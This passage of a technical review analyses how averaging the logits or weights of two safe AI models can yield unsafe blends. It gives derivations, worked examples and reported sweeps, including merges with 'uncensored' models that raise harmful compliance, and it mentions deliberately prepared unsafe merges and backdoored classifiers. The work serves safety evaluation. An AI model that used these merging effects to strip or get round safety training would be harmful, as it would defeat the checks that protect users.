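When actions are numbers, such as steering angles or motor torques, software can run both policies and average their commands. Suppose a drone is flying towards a pole and crashes if its path comes within half a metre of the pole's centre. Policy 0 passes one metre to the left of the centre and policy 1 passes one metre to the right. If λ is the weight on policy 1, the blended path passes 2λ − 1 metres to the right, so every blend between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75 crashes every time, although neither policy crashes on its own.

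Blending two safe policies can produce an unsafe one when the safe actions don't form a convex set, which is a set that contains every point between any two of its members. Speeds below 50 km/h form a convex set, but positions to the left or right of a pole don't, because the pole lies between them. If the safe actions in every state form a convex set, and both policies always choose from that set, then every blend does too. The control engineers' shared energy function gives a guarantee because the commands that lower it in a given state form a convex set.

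"In every state" is a demanding condition because a blend can reach states that neither policy reaches alone. Test runs of the two policies don't show how either policy would act in those states.

Designers of robot controllers can avoid the problem by keeping the options separate. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) treats a learned policy's proposed paths as a mixture of distinct options and searches for a safe path that fits the mixture. When a wall blocked the way in one episode, this filter redirected the robot to another goal, whereas a filter that considered only one option stalled. The new filter had no collisions in the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot with a safe plan now will still have one at the next step.

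### Averaging log-probabilities

Nobody can average the words "yes" and "no". But a language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Averaging logits therefore multiplies probabilities. For a whole answer y, the blend is

p_λ(y) = p0(y)^(1−λ) p1(y)^λ / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of p0(y)^(1−λ) p1(y)^λ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

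Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their version of this multi-objective decoding. Its justification comes from how RLHF works. Training usually maximises a reward R minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model π_ref. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The argument has three steps:

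1. The best policy for reward R0 is proportional to π_ref exp(R0/β), and likewise for R1.
2. The best policy for the weighted reward (1 − λ)R0 + λR1 is proportional to π_ref exp(((1 − λ)R0 + λR1)/β).
3. Because the weights add up to one, this is the product p0^(1−λ) p1^λ, rescaled.

If each endpoint is optimal for its own reward, the blend is optimal for the weighted reward without further training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which combining policies trained for several rewards reduces to a weighted sum of their logits.

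Optimality for the two rewards does not limit harm that neither reward measures. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only B is harmful. In this invented example, the endpoint policies give A, B and C the probabilities p0 = (0.989, 0.01, 0.001) and p1 = (0.001, 0.01, 0.989).

| λ | A | B (harmful) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
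| 0.25 | 91.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.1% | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

Before rescaling, B's weight is 0.01 at every setting. At the midpoint, A and C each have a weight of √(0.989 × 0.001), or about 0.031, because one of the two models gives each of them a probability of only 0.001. The three weights add up to Z = 0.073, so rescaling raises B's probability to 0.01/0.073, or 13.7%. With a pass mark of 2%, both endpoints would pass at 1%, but every blend from about λ = 0.10 to λ = 0.90 would fail.

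A model that always gives its most probable answer can fail too. With p0 = (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) and p1 = (0.001, 0.099, 0.9), the endpoints answer A and C, so neither gives the harmful answer, B. Between λ = 0.32 and 0.68, B is the blend's most probable answer, so the blend always gives it.

Multiplying probabilities is one of a family of rules that Chan and colleagues analyse. At one end of the family, a blend gives high probability only to answers that all the models find likely. At the other end, one model's support is enough. Applied with equal weights to the endpoints in the table, the rules give very different harm rates:

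| Rule for combining the two probabilities | Harm rate at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 83.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 71.4% |
| Product (averaged log-probabilities) | 13.7% |
| Ordinary average | 1.0% |
| Quadratic mean | 0.7% |
| Maximum | 0.5% |

Chan and colleagues found in experiments on text-generation tasks that consensus-seeking rules such as the product consistently did better than averaging probabilities. A developer who chose a rule for its task performance could therefore choose one that raises harm in cases like this.

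The product lowers harm when the models share a safe answer and only one of them is prone to the harmful one. If the probability of harm is 2% in one model and 0.01% in the other, and both otherwise give the same safe answer, the probability at the midpoint is 0.14%, compared with 1.0% for an ordinary average. Results from Shi and colleagues fit this pattern. Their three models scored 5, 0 and 1.1 on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text where lower is better. Three blends of these models with different weights scored 0.01, 0.63 and 0.58, while weighted averages of the separate scores would have been about 2.0, 3.2 and 3.9. Three blends are too few to rule out a worse result at other weights.

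Liu and colleagues' results are less favourable. They trained small models at several levels of caution, then blended the logits of neighbouring models to reach the levels in between. On their safety benchmark, where higher scores are safer, the blend for level 0.6 scored 8.45, lower than the models trained at 0.5 (8.87) and 0.7 (8.78). The blend for 0.8 also scored below both of the models it combined, by a smaller amount, but the blends for 0.2 and 0.4 scored between theirs. Scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the dip at 0.6 is suggestive and the one at 0.8 could be noise.

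### A bound from how much the endpoints overlap

How harm changes with λ depends on the log-ratio ℓ(y) = log(p1(y)/p0(y)), which measures how much more probable an answer is under model 1 than under model 0. Shi and colleagues' theorems are about reward. The slope and the bounds on harm below are original derivations from the blending formula, except where credited to them.

Differentiating log p_λ(y) with respect to λ gives ℓ(y) minus the blend's average of ℓ. Summing over the set H of harmful answers gives

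dp_λ(H)/dλ = Cov(1_H, ℓ)

where 1_H is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is over answers drawn from the blend. Harm rises with λ when harmful answers have a higher log-ratio than the average answer. In the three-answer example, ℓ is −6.9 for A, 0 for B and +6.9 for C. At small λ nearly every answer is A, so the average is close to −6.9. B is well above that, and its share grows, even though both models give it exactly the same probability.

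A covariance of this kind cannot exceed a quarter of the range of ℓ, which limits the rate of change. In the example, the limit is 3.4 per unit of λ, but the true slope never exceeds about 0.45.

A more useful bound comes from Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products:

p_λ(H) ≤ p0(H)^(1−λ) p1(H)^λ / Z(λ)

The numerator is a geometric mean of the two endpoint harm rates, so it never exceeds the larger one. The bound can exceed that rate only because of the denominator, Z(λ), which measures how much the two distributions overlap. Z(λ) equals 1 when the models are identical and approaches 0 when they almost never give the same answers. The bound is exact when there is only one harmful answer, which is why it reproduces the 13.7%.

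Z stays close to 1 when the endpoint models behave alike. If no answer's probability differs between them by more than a factor of k, then Z(λ) is at least 2√k/(k + 1), and no blend's harm rate exceeds the larger endpoint rate times (k + 1)/(2√k). That multiplier is 1.06 for k = 2, 1.74 for k = 10 and 5.05 for k = 100. As with the blended controllers, the margin a developer needs at the endpoints depends on how much the endpoints differ.

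Few real models satisfy a limit on every possible answer, but average divergences are enough. The logarithm of Z(λ) is a convex function of λ, so it lies above its tangent lines at both endpoints. The slopes of those lines are −KL(p0‖p1) at λ = 0 and KL(p1‖p0) at λ = 1. If neither divergence exceeds K, then Z(λ) is at least e^(−K/2) at every setting, and so

p_λ(H) ≤ e^(K/2) × max(p0(H), p1(H))

A developer can estimate K without running any intermediate blend, by sampling answers from each endpoint and recording the probability each model assigns to them. If both endpoints are at half the pass mark on a prompt, every blend passes on that prompt as long as K is at most 1.38. In the three-answer example, K is 6.8 and the bound is 30%, which is weak. A limit on average harm over many prompts requires K to hold on each prompt. A small average divergence is not enough, because the models can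 still differ greatly on a few prompts, and the extra harm may be concentrated there.

Shi and colleagues prove a related bound while studying how errors in the endpoints affect reward. Z is at least e^(−C) if KL(π_ref‖π_i) is at most C for each endpoint π_i. They argue that C should be small because training penalises distance from the reference model. But the usual penalty is on KL(π_i‖π_ref), and the two directions can differ greatly after safety training. For example, if the reference model gives a class of answers a 10% probability, and training cuts it to one in a million and scales up everything else equally, the penalised divergence is about 0.11. The divergence in the bound is about 1.06, which allows harm to rise by a factor of 2.9.

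None of these bounds on harm covers settings outside the range from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues tried such settings with one model tuned for better answers and another for safer ones. With all the weight on the first model, the harmlessness score was −8.26. It fell to −11.96 with weights of 2 and −1, and to −14.88 with weights of 5 and −4.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The formula for p_λ applies to whole answers, but language models write one token at a time. In practice, decoders multiply the two models' next-token probabilities and rescale at every step. The Z at each step depends on the tokens already written, so different answers have their probabilities divided by different series of Z values. The result can differ greatly from the whole-answer blend.

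Suppose both models start their answer with "Sure" 10% of the time, and otherwise start with "Sorry" and refuse. After "Sure", they choose between A, B and C with the probabilities in the first three-answer example. Each model has a harm rate of 0.1%. At the midpoint, the whole-answer blend has a harm rate of 0.11%, because it gives little weight to any answer that begins with "Sure". A token-by-token decoder still picks "Sure" 10% of the time and then B 13.7% of the time, so its total harm rate is 1.37%. The divergence between whole answers is K = 0.68, which gives a bound of 0.14% for the whole-answer blend. The token-by-token decoder's harm rate is almost ten times that bound.

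Token-by-token decoding can be safer than blending whole answers. Suppose 1% of each model's answers start with a word that leads to the same harmful text in both models. The other 99% are safe, but the models phrase them differently, with 99.9% of each model's safe answers in its own phrasing. A token-by-token decoder keeps the harm rate at 1%. The whole-answer blend favors text the models share, so its harm rate at the midpoint is 13.8%.

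Chan and colleagues show the gap in GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for names of physicists who were also authors. Compared with the whole-answer product, the token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-answer product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

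Their proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, builds many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly reweights them. It approaches the whole-answer blend as the number of partial answers grows. Shi and colleagues decode token by token and list the possible loss of performance as a limitation of their method.

Under either method, the guarantee weakens as answers get longer. The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.01 per token becomes 5 over 500 tokens, which makes the multiplier e^(K/2) about 12. A token-by-token decoder has the same multiplier only if the divergence stays within 0.01 in both directions after every possible beginning of an answer, including beginnings that neither endpoint is likely to produce.

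### Averaging weights

Interpolating two models' weights is similar to averaging their logits when the weights are close. If each logit changes almost linearly with λ along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the blended model's logits are almost the weighted averages of the endpoints' logits. Rame and colleagues derive this by a Taylor expansion, with an error proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

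The smaller that error is, the more closely the previous analysis applies. If a logit's second derivative with respect to λ never exceeds D in magnitude, the logit differs from the straight line by at most D/8. If every logit is within 0.1 of its straight line, each next-token probability is within a factor of about 1.22 of what averaged logits would give. This error is small for one token but can compound over a long answer. Even with no error, weight averaging behaves like a token-by-token logit blend, including the rise from 1% to 13.7%.

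Shi and colleagues note that if the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging logits. They contrast this with attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word matters. Attention multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices, Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so two models can give identical answers on every test while their matrices have opposite signs. Averaging their weights multiplies each attention score by (1 − 2λ)². At the midpoint every score in that layer is zero, so the layer treats all earlier words alike. Fine-tuning two copies of one model would not normally reverse these signs, but the example shows that the endpoints' behaviour alone cannot guarantee how a blend will behave.

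Shi and colleagues also prove that weight averaging can miss the best compromise. They construct a two-layer network with three possible answers and three experts, each of which raises the logit of one answer. When the experts are averaged with weights λ1, λ2 and λ3, the resulting network has logits of λ1², λ2² and λ3², because averaging shrinks each expert's contribution in both layers. For one choice of preferences, no blend of the three experts gives the optimal probabilities. In the earlier three-answer example, if the logit advantages of A and C were also products of two weights, they would fall to a quarter at the midpoint instead of a half, and harm would rise to 47%.

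Averaging weights can also create a harmful behaviour that averaging logits would not. Suppose that a harmful answer's logit contains the term uv, where u is a weight in an early layer and v is a weight in a later one. Suppose also that training gives model 0 the values u = s and v = 0, and model 1 the values u = 0 and v = s. Along the line between them, u = (1 − λ)s and v = λs, so the term is λ(1 − λ)s², which is zero at both ends. With s² = 20, it reaches 5 at the midpoint, which multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 148. A harm rate of 0.1% at the endpoints becomes 12.9%. If the models agree on everything else, averaging their logits would leave the harm rate at 0.1%.

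### What the rewarded-soups theory covers

The most developed argument for weight averaging is Rame and colleagues' theory of rewarded soups. It assumes that a blend at least matches its parents' weighted average on every trained reward, and that the blends include all the best compromises, meaning those where no reward can rise unless another falls. If the second assumption holds and a user's preference is a weighted sum of the trained rewards with no negative weights, some blend is optimal for that user.

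Rame and colleagues support both hypotheses with a simplified model, which they consider realistic when the fine-tuned weights stay close together. In the model, each reward peaks at the weights of the expert trained for it and falls in proportion to the square of the distance from them. If each reward falls equally fast in all directions, the best weights for any compromise lie on the line between two experts, or inside the triangle formed by three.

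If the steepness varies by direction, a single λ can't suit every parameter, so the blend loses some reward. Rame and colleagues bound this loss using M, the largest ratio between the two hills' curvatures in any direction. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's. For a user who values both equally, the loss is at most 0.03 when M = 2 and 0.17 when M = 10.

These assumptions concern only the trained rewards, so a separate harm measure can have any shape, including a peak between the experts. In the simplest version of the model, the rewards along the line are R0 = 1 − λ² and R1 = 1 − (1 − λ)². Both are 0.75 at the midpoint, well above the endpoint average of 0.5, so the blend looks like a success. Yet the theory also allows an untrained harm rate of 0.4 + 10.4λ(1 − λ) per cent, which could be 0.4% at both ends and 3% at the midpoint.

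In this example, harm rises in exact proportion to the gain in total reward. That could happen if the blend were more capable than either expert at both harmful and useful tasks. The user would then want to minimise a sum of the rewards, but the theory covers only users who want to increase such a sum.

Rame and colleagues state that linear mode connectivity lacks full theoretical guarantees and that their theory covers only preferences that are linear in the trained rewards. In their image-captioning experiments, blends also improved on the endpoints for some metrics that are not linear in those rewards. In image generation, results got worse when they added an unsafe-image detection reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. They expect weaker results when rewards conflict completely, because training then moves the endpoints further apart.

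Merging specialised language models can sharply reduce their performance. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems falls from about 85% to below 50% as the coding expert's share rises, and no intermediate blend matches both experts.

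## Safety measured along the line between two language models

Averaging the weights of two safe models can in principle produce an unsafe one, but only measurement can show how often this happens. Two recent sweeps include safety tests at enough values of λ to check for dips in safety between the endpoints. One sweep moves from a pre-trained model to its instruction-tuned version, and the other adds a new skill to a finished chat model.

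### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

Hu and colleagues, who blend pre-trained base models with their instruction-tuned versions to restore calibration, ran two safety tests on Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they tested the base model (λ = 0), the instruction-tuned model (λ = 1) and nine blends in between. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, so a lower score is safer.

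| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
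| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

On ToxiGen, most of the benefit of instruction tuning appears in the last tenth of the range. Gemma gains 43.2 points in total, and 28.2 of them come between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so a Gemma blend with 90% of its weight on the instruction-tuned model scores closer to the base model than to the instruction-tuned one. Qwen gains 24.7 points over the same tenth, which is more than its total gain of 22.5, because its score first falls below the base model's.

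A developer would not detect this problem by testing how well Gemma follows instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit requests such as a minimum word count, Gemma at λ = 0.9 scores between 74% and 76% under three blending rules, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned model.

The jump may not be entirely real. Other models' IFEval scores also jump over the last tenth, from 57% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models may change sharply near λ = 1, or the official instruction-tuned models may have been run under slightly different conditions from the blends, such as another prompt format, although Hu and colleagues report no such difference. Tests at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 could help settle the question.

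### What the ToxiGen score measures

Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generative toxicity, which suggests that the model writes text and a judge checks it. But they ran their evaluations in the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard package whose note for the *ToxiGen* task defines it as classifying a given text as hateful or not hateful. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes a similar multiple-choice version, scored by mean accuracy. The dataset supports both uses, and *Eureka* (2024) evaluates models separately as classifiers and on the text they generate.

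A language model wrote the statements. In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues asked people to rate a test set of them, partly on whether each would be harmful to anyone. A score of 58.2 therefore most likely means that the model labelled 58.2% of the statements correctly. The score does not measure how often the model writes toxic text, because a model can recognise hate speech and still write it on request, or fail to recognise it and never write any.

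The scoring also casts doubt on the flat stretch in Gemma's results. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) lists 940 statements for its ToxiGen test. If Hu and colleagues used the same number, 43.2% is 406 correct answers and 43.3% is 407, a difference of one statement over half the range. A score that changes this little and is below the 50% expected from random guessing probably comes from a model that gives almost every statement the same label. The probabilities of the two labels could then shift steadily from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 without changing which label is more probable, and the score would barely change.

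If that explanation is right, a model that always chose the other label would score 56.8%. Qwen's nine blends score 57.8% to 59.3%, only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points higher.

### Is every blend at least as safe as the base model?

In Hu and colleagues' table, merged models score worse than their base model in 24 of 36 comparisons. All nine merged Qwen models score below the base model on ToxiGen, and all nine merged Gemma models score above it on hazardous knowledge. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion, as stated, that no merged model is less safe than the base model.

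Sampling error could explain some of these differences. On 940 statements, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. Qwen's lowest-scoring blend, at 57.8%, is 2.5 points below the base model, a gap that two separate samples of statements could easily produce. Picking the lowest of nine blends also exaggerates the dip, since their average is 58.3%, or 2.0 points below the base. But every model labelled the same statements, which makes the comparison more precise. A net loss of 2.5 points is significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than about 15% of the statements changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The published averages don't show how many changed, so the ToxiGen dip is only suggestive.

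The evidence on hazardous knowledge is stronger. WMDP has 3,668 questions, so its margins are about half as wide. Gemma's highest-scoring blends reach 58.8%, which is 2.6 points above the base model and 2.4 above the instruction-tuned one. Both gaps slightly exceed the 95% margin even for separate samples, though here too we are comparing the worst of nine blends. Qwen's highest score, 62.5% at λ = 0.7, is 1.7 points above its base model, which is within that margin.

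These small differences can decide whether a blend passes. If a developer set a maximum WMDP score of 57% for Gemma, both endpoints would pass, at 56.2% and 56.4%, but all nine blends would fail. With a limit of 61% for Qwen, both endpoints would pass, but the six blends from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0.9 would fail. These limits are hypothetical, but the measured scores show that testing only the endpoints can miss failing blends. However, no blend in the table is more than 2.5 points worse than the worse of its two endpoints, so requiring both endpoints to be at least 3 points below the limit would have ensured that every blend passed.

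The rise in hazardous knowledge probably comes from the same improvement that makes blending attractive. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, is 42.4% at one end of the line and 39.8% at the other, but reaches about 44% in between. A blend that answers more chemistry and computing questions correctly will probably also answer more of the dangerous questions in those subjects correctly.

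Hu and colleagues also argue that a blend adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This would hold if a blend could do nothing harmful that the base model couldn't. But at λ = 0.5 Gemma follows 47% of IFEval's instructions, compared with 19% for the base model, while its ToxiGen score has hardly changed. A model that follows instructions much better without becoming safer could be more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

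### Adding a skill to a chat model

The other large sweep starts from models that already have safety training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, introduce the SkillSafe-Bench benchmark and use it to test 120 merged models. They added each of two task vectors separately to three chat models. One vector came from a mathematics fine-tune and the other from an "uncensored" model, a public version whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse. They combined the weights by four methods, each at five coefficients (λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1).

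Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. An answer counted as harmful compliance only if two judge models both labelled it unsafe. The table gives the percentage of such answers for plain task arithmetic, where λ = 0 is the unmerged chat model.

| Chat model and added skill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
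| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The uncensored skill raises harmful compliance at every step. The mathematics skill lowers it on Qwen and Llama but raises it on Mistral by about as much as the uncensored skill does. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training, which almost any merge can erode. Rates under the four merging methods differ by at most 3.5 points at any setting, so the shape of each curve depends mainly on the chat model and the skill.

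Most of the apparent benefit of mathematics is a scoring artefact. Ma and colleagues trace it to requests for copyrighted text, where the official check for word-for-word copying doesn't confirm the judges' verdicts. The level of every curve also depends on the judges. The two-judge rule matched the researchers' hand labels on 84 of 100 answers, and one of the judges, Llama Guard 3, gave rates 10 to 40 points higher when used alone. A pass mark is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also names the judge.

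To judge untested settings, it is most useful to compare each interior blend with the two ends of its range. The full results contain 24 curves, one for each combination of three chat models, two skills and four methods. In 20 of them, no interior blend is worse than both ends. In the other four, all for Mistral with mathematics, the largest excess over the worse end is 1.5 points (six requests out of 400), well within sampling error. If the pass mark were 20%, eight curves would pass at both ends, and so would all 32 of their interior blends.

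That is encouraging for anyone who tests only endpoints, but the 32 blends provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would. They involve two chat models, one skill and the same 400 requests, and the four methods are nearly duplicates of one another. Ma and colleagues also found that passing tests with fixed prompts did not predict how well a model resisted deliberate attacks.

Three results at λ = 0.6 show that the rates at two endpoints can reveal little about the rates between them. Ma and colleagues merged the original Qwen, which has a rate of 19.5%, with each of three uncensored versions. They used the version whose own rate is 61% for the 120 merged models, and tested the other two only at λ = 0.6. The measured rates are shown next to straight-line predictions from the endpoint rates.

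| Rate of the uncensored model alone | Straight-line prediction at λ = 0.6 | Measured at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 44% | 46% |
| 63% | 46% | 47% |
| 68% | 49% | 62% |

Two of the merges are within two points of the line. The third has a barrier of 13 points, although its endpoints look much like the others'. This merge is still less harmful than the uncensored model, but a developer who assumed a straight line would have badly underestimated its rate.

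### Smooth curves and reversals

Other sweeps from 2026 found mostly orderly changes in safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) moves the weights of three chat models along a "danger" direction or a "safety" direction, both derived from training. All three models' safety scores fell consistently along the danger directions. Along the safety direction, scores rose consistently for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had a high score and little room to improve. The method relies on these directions only close to the starting model, an idea related to the "safety basins" that other researchers have mapped around trained models.

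*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) blends models' output scores instead of their weights, with a strength α that controls how much influence a safer model has. On two sets of harmful requests, refusals rise from 38.0% at α = 0.10 to 91.0% at α = 0.50, then level off at 90.4% at α = 0.75. On the 520 requests in one of the sets, refusals rise from 41% to 81% between α = 0.10 and α = 0.25, so a small change in α makes a large difference in that range. As α increases, the blend also refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous, with refusals reaching 24.4% on one test at α = 0.50.

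*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copies blocks of weights from a model with safety training into its unaligned counterpart. This is like a blend in which each block has its own λ, set to either 0 or 1. Adding aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal, and a selected subset of the blocks could outperform the full set. Switching blocks one at a time can therefore make the model less safe at some steps on the way to the aligned model.

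A merge can also preserve one kind of safety and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one to judge how harmful a request is and the other to refuse harmful requests. They merged the copies by four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81–85% of the harmful requests, but they judged the level of harm correctly at most 12.9% of the time. A test of refusals alone would have missed this loss. Choudhary and colleagues found that the refusal training had changed the weights more, so its changes dominated the merge. Research cited by Ma and colleagues shows that models can even be deliberately prepared so that each is safe on its own but the merged model is unsafe.

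The theory of merging doesn't yet explain which pairs of models will behave well. Song and Zheng's survey covers safety alignment as an application, but it defines connectivity between models by training loss, which can stay low while safety gets worse.

### Choosing λ by a capability score

Developers don't pick λ at random, so a range of λ with poor safety matters most if their selection method tends to pick values in it. Many methods select for ability. Hu and colleagues look for the blend with the best accuracy and calibration, and they report that a default of λ = 0.5 works well across their benchmarks. At that setting, the Gemma blend scores 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. But on ToxiGen it scores 43.3%, about half the instruction-tuned model's 86.4%.

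Researchers can choose the blending weight by testing capability even when the purpose of the blend is safety. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, retrained models to stay safe when their internal activations are disturbed, then blended them with the originals to recover lost ability. They used the largest weight on the retrained model, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test within 5 points of the original. The chosen weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They measured the safety of the blends after choosing these weights.

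Including safety in the objective helps only if safety has enough weight. *SLIM* (2026) chooses among blends of several expert models by averaging their predicted scores for instruction following, mathematics, code, multilingual ability and safety. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety expert's coefficient is 0.30 when safety counts as much as each of the other scores, but zero when it counts half as much. For Gemma-2-9B, the coefficient falls to zero only when safety has no weight. These coefficients come from a formula fitted to measured blends, without new safety tests for each choice.

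### What a grid of settings can miss

A sweep in steps of 0.1 or 0.2 works well for finding wide features, such as an overall rise or fall in safety with λ, a change that happens mostly near one end, or a broad dip in the middle. Either sweep would have detected the blended controller's instability between λ = 0.017 and λ = 0.372.

If a failing stretch is only 0.05 wide and could be anywhere between two tested settings, a grid with steps of 0.1 has a 50% chance of missing it, and a grid with steps of 0.2 has a 75% chance. The measurements are also too sparse to show the shape of the curves where they are steepest. When Ma and colleagues add the mathematics skill to Llama, its harmful compliance falls from 17.0% to 7.5% between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, then stays nearly flat, so almost all of the change happens between two neighbouring measurements. A tester who sees a large gap between neighbouring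 results at least knows where to add more settings, but has no such clue when neighbouring results match.

Hu and colleagues' capability results include a real case in which a grid of tested settings could mislead. When they blended Qwen2.5-7B by plain weight averaging, its IFEval scores at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 were 31%, 43%, 50% and 57%. Anyone who saw only those four scores would expect a smooth rise, with a little over 53% at λ = 0.7. The measured score there was 34%, and the scores at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 were 23%, 27% and 33%. These swings are far too large to be explained by sampling error on IFEval's 541 prompts.

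The erratic IFEval scores may still be a quirk of the test. Blends along an arc at the same settings rise smoothly on IFEval, apart from a small dip at λ = 0.9, and the two kinds of blend agree to within about half a point on two other benchmarks. A slight change in the format of the answers may have made many of them fail IFEval's automatic checks. Safety tests that look for particular refusal phrases could be just as sensitive to format, so anyone who found an erratic safety curve would need to read the answers closely before attributing it to the blending.

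Model size may affect how closely spaced the tested values of λ need to be. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy changes smoothly with λ in their larger models and can be more volatile in the smaller ones. They measured safety in only one size of each family, so it isn't known whether safety follows the same pattern. Their safety tests also stop at λ = 1. They did test Gemma's capabilities beyond that point, and its IFEval score fell from 75% at λ = 1.1 to 10% at λ = 2.

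Testing more settings doesn't make up for using too few prompts at each one. With 400 prompts, a 1% limit on harmful compliance allows four harmful answers. A blend with a true rate of 2% would give four or fewer, and so pass, about one time in ten. Ma and colleagues' curves can't show how a model behaves near a 1% limit, because the lowest harmful-compliance rate among their 120 merged models is 6%.

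## Robustness barriers and the safe region around a trained model

Because a sweep along one line doesn't measure how far a model can move safely in other directions, researchers have changed networks' weights in many directions and measured one property at each point. Experiments on small image classifiers show how a property can disappear between two networks that both have it.

### A robustness barrier between image classifiers

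An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel too slightly to notice. Adversarial training builds resistance by generating such images throughout training and teaching the network to label them correctly. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this resistance survives on a path between two networks.

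They trained the two networks separately and joined them by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w1 + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w2

Here w1 and w2 are the endpoint weights, t has the same role as λ, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. To find θ, they repeatedly picked a random t, built the model at that point and adjusted θ to lower that model's ordinary loss. They then attacked nine models, from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9, with new altered images for each. The attack could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

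On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhao and colleagues found no barrier in ordinary loss between any pair of networks. The loss under attack, however, peaked between the endpoints, most clearly when one or both had adversarial training. Even when both endpoints were resistant to attack, the models between them were less resistant. Zhao and colleagues plot the height of this peak but don't state it as a number. They also found peaks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but didn't test two resistant networks there.

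Properties can also improve along a path. Zhao and colleagues joined two networks that each had a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a network give the attacker's chosen label when a small white block appears in the image. The trigger worked at least 98% of the time on both endpoints. After they trained the curve on 2,500 clean images, it worked 1.1% of the time on the model at t = 0.1. That model was also slightly more accurate on clean images than either endpoint.

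Zhao and colleagues explain the robustness hill by the shape of the loss around each image. If an attacker changes an image x by a small amount δ, the loss becomes approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

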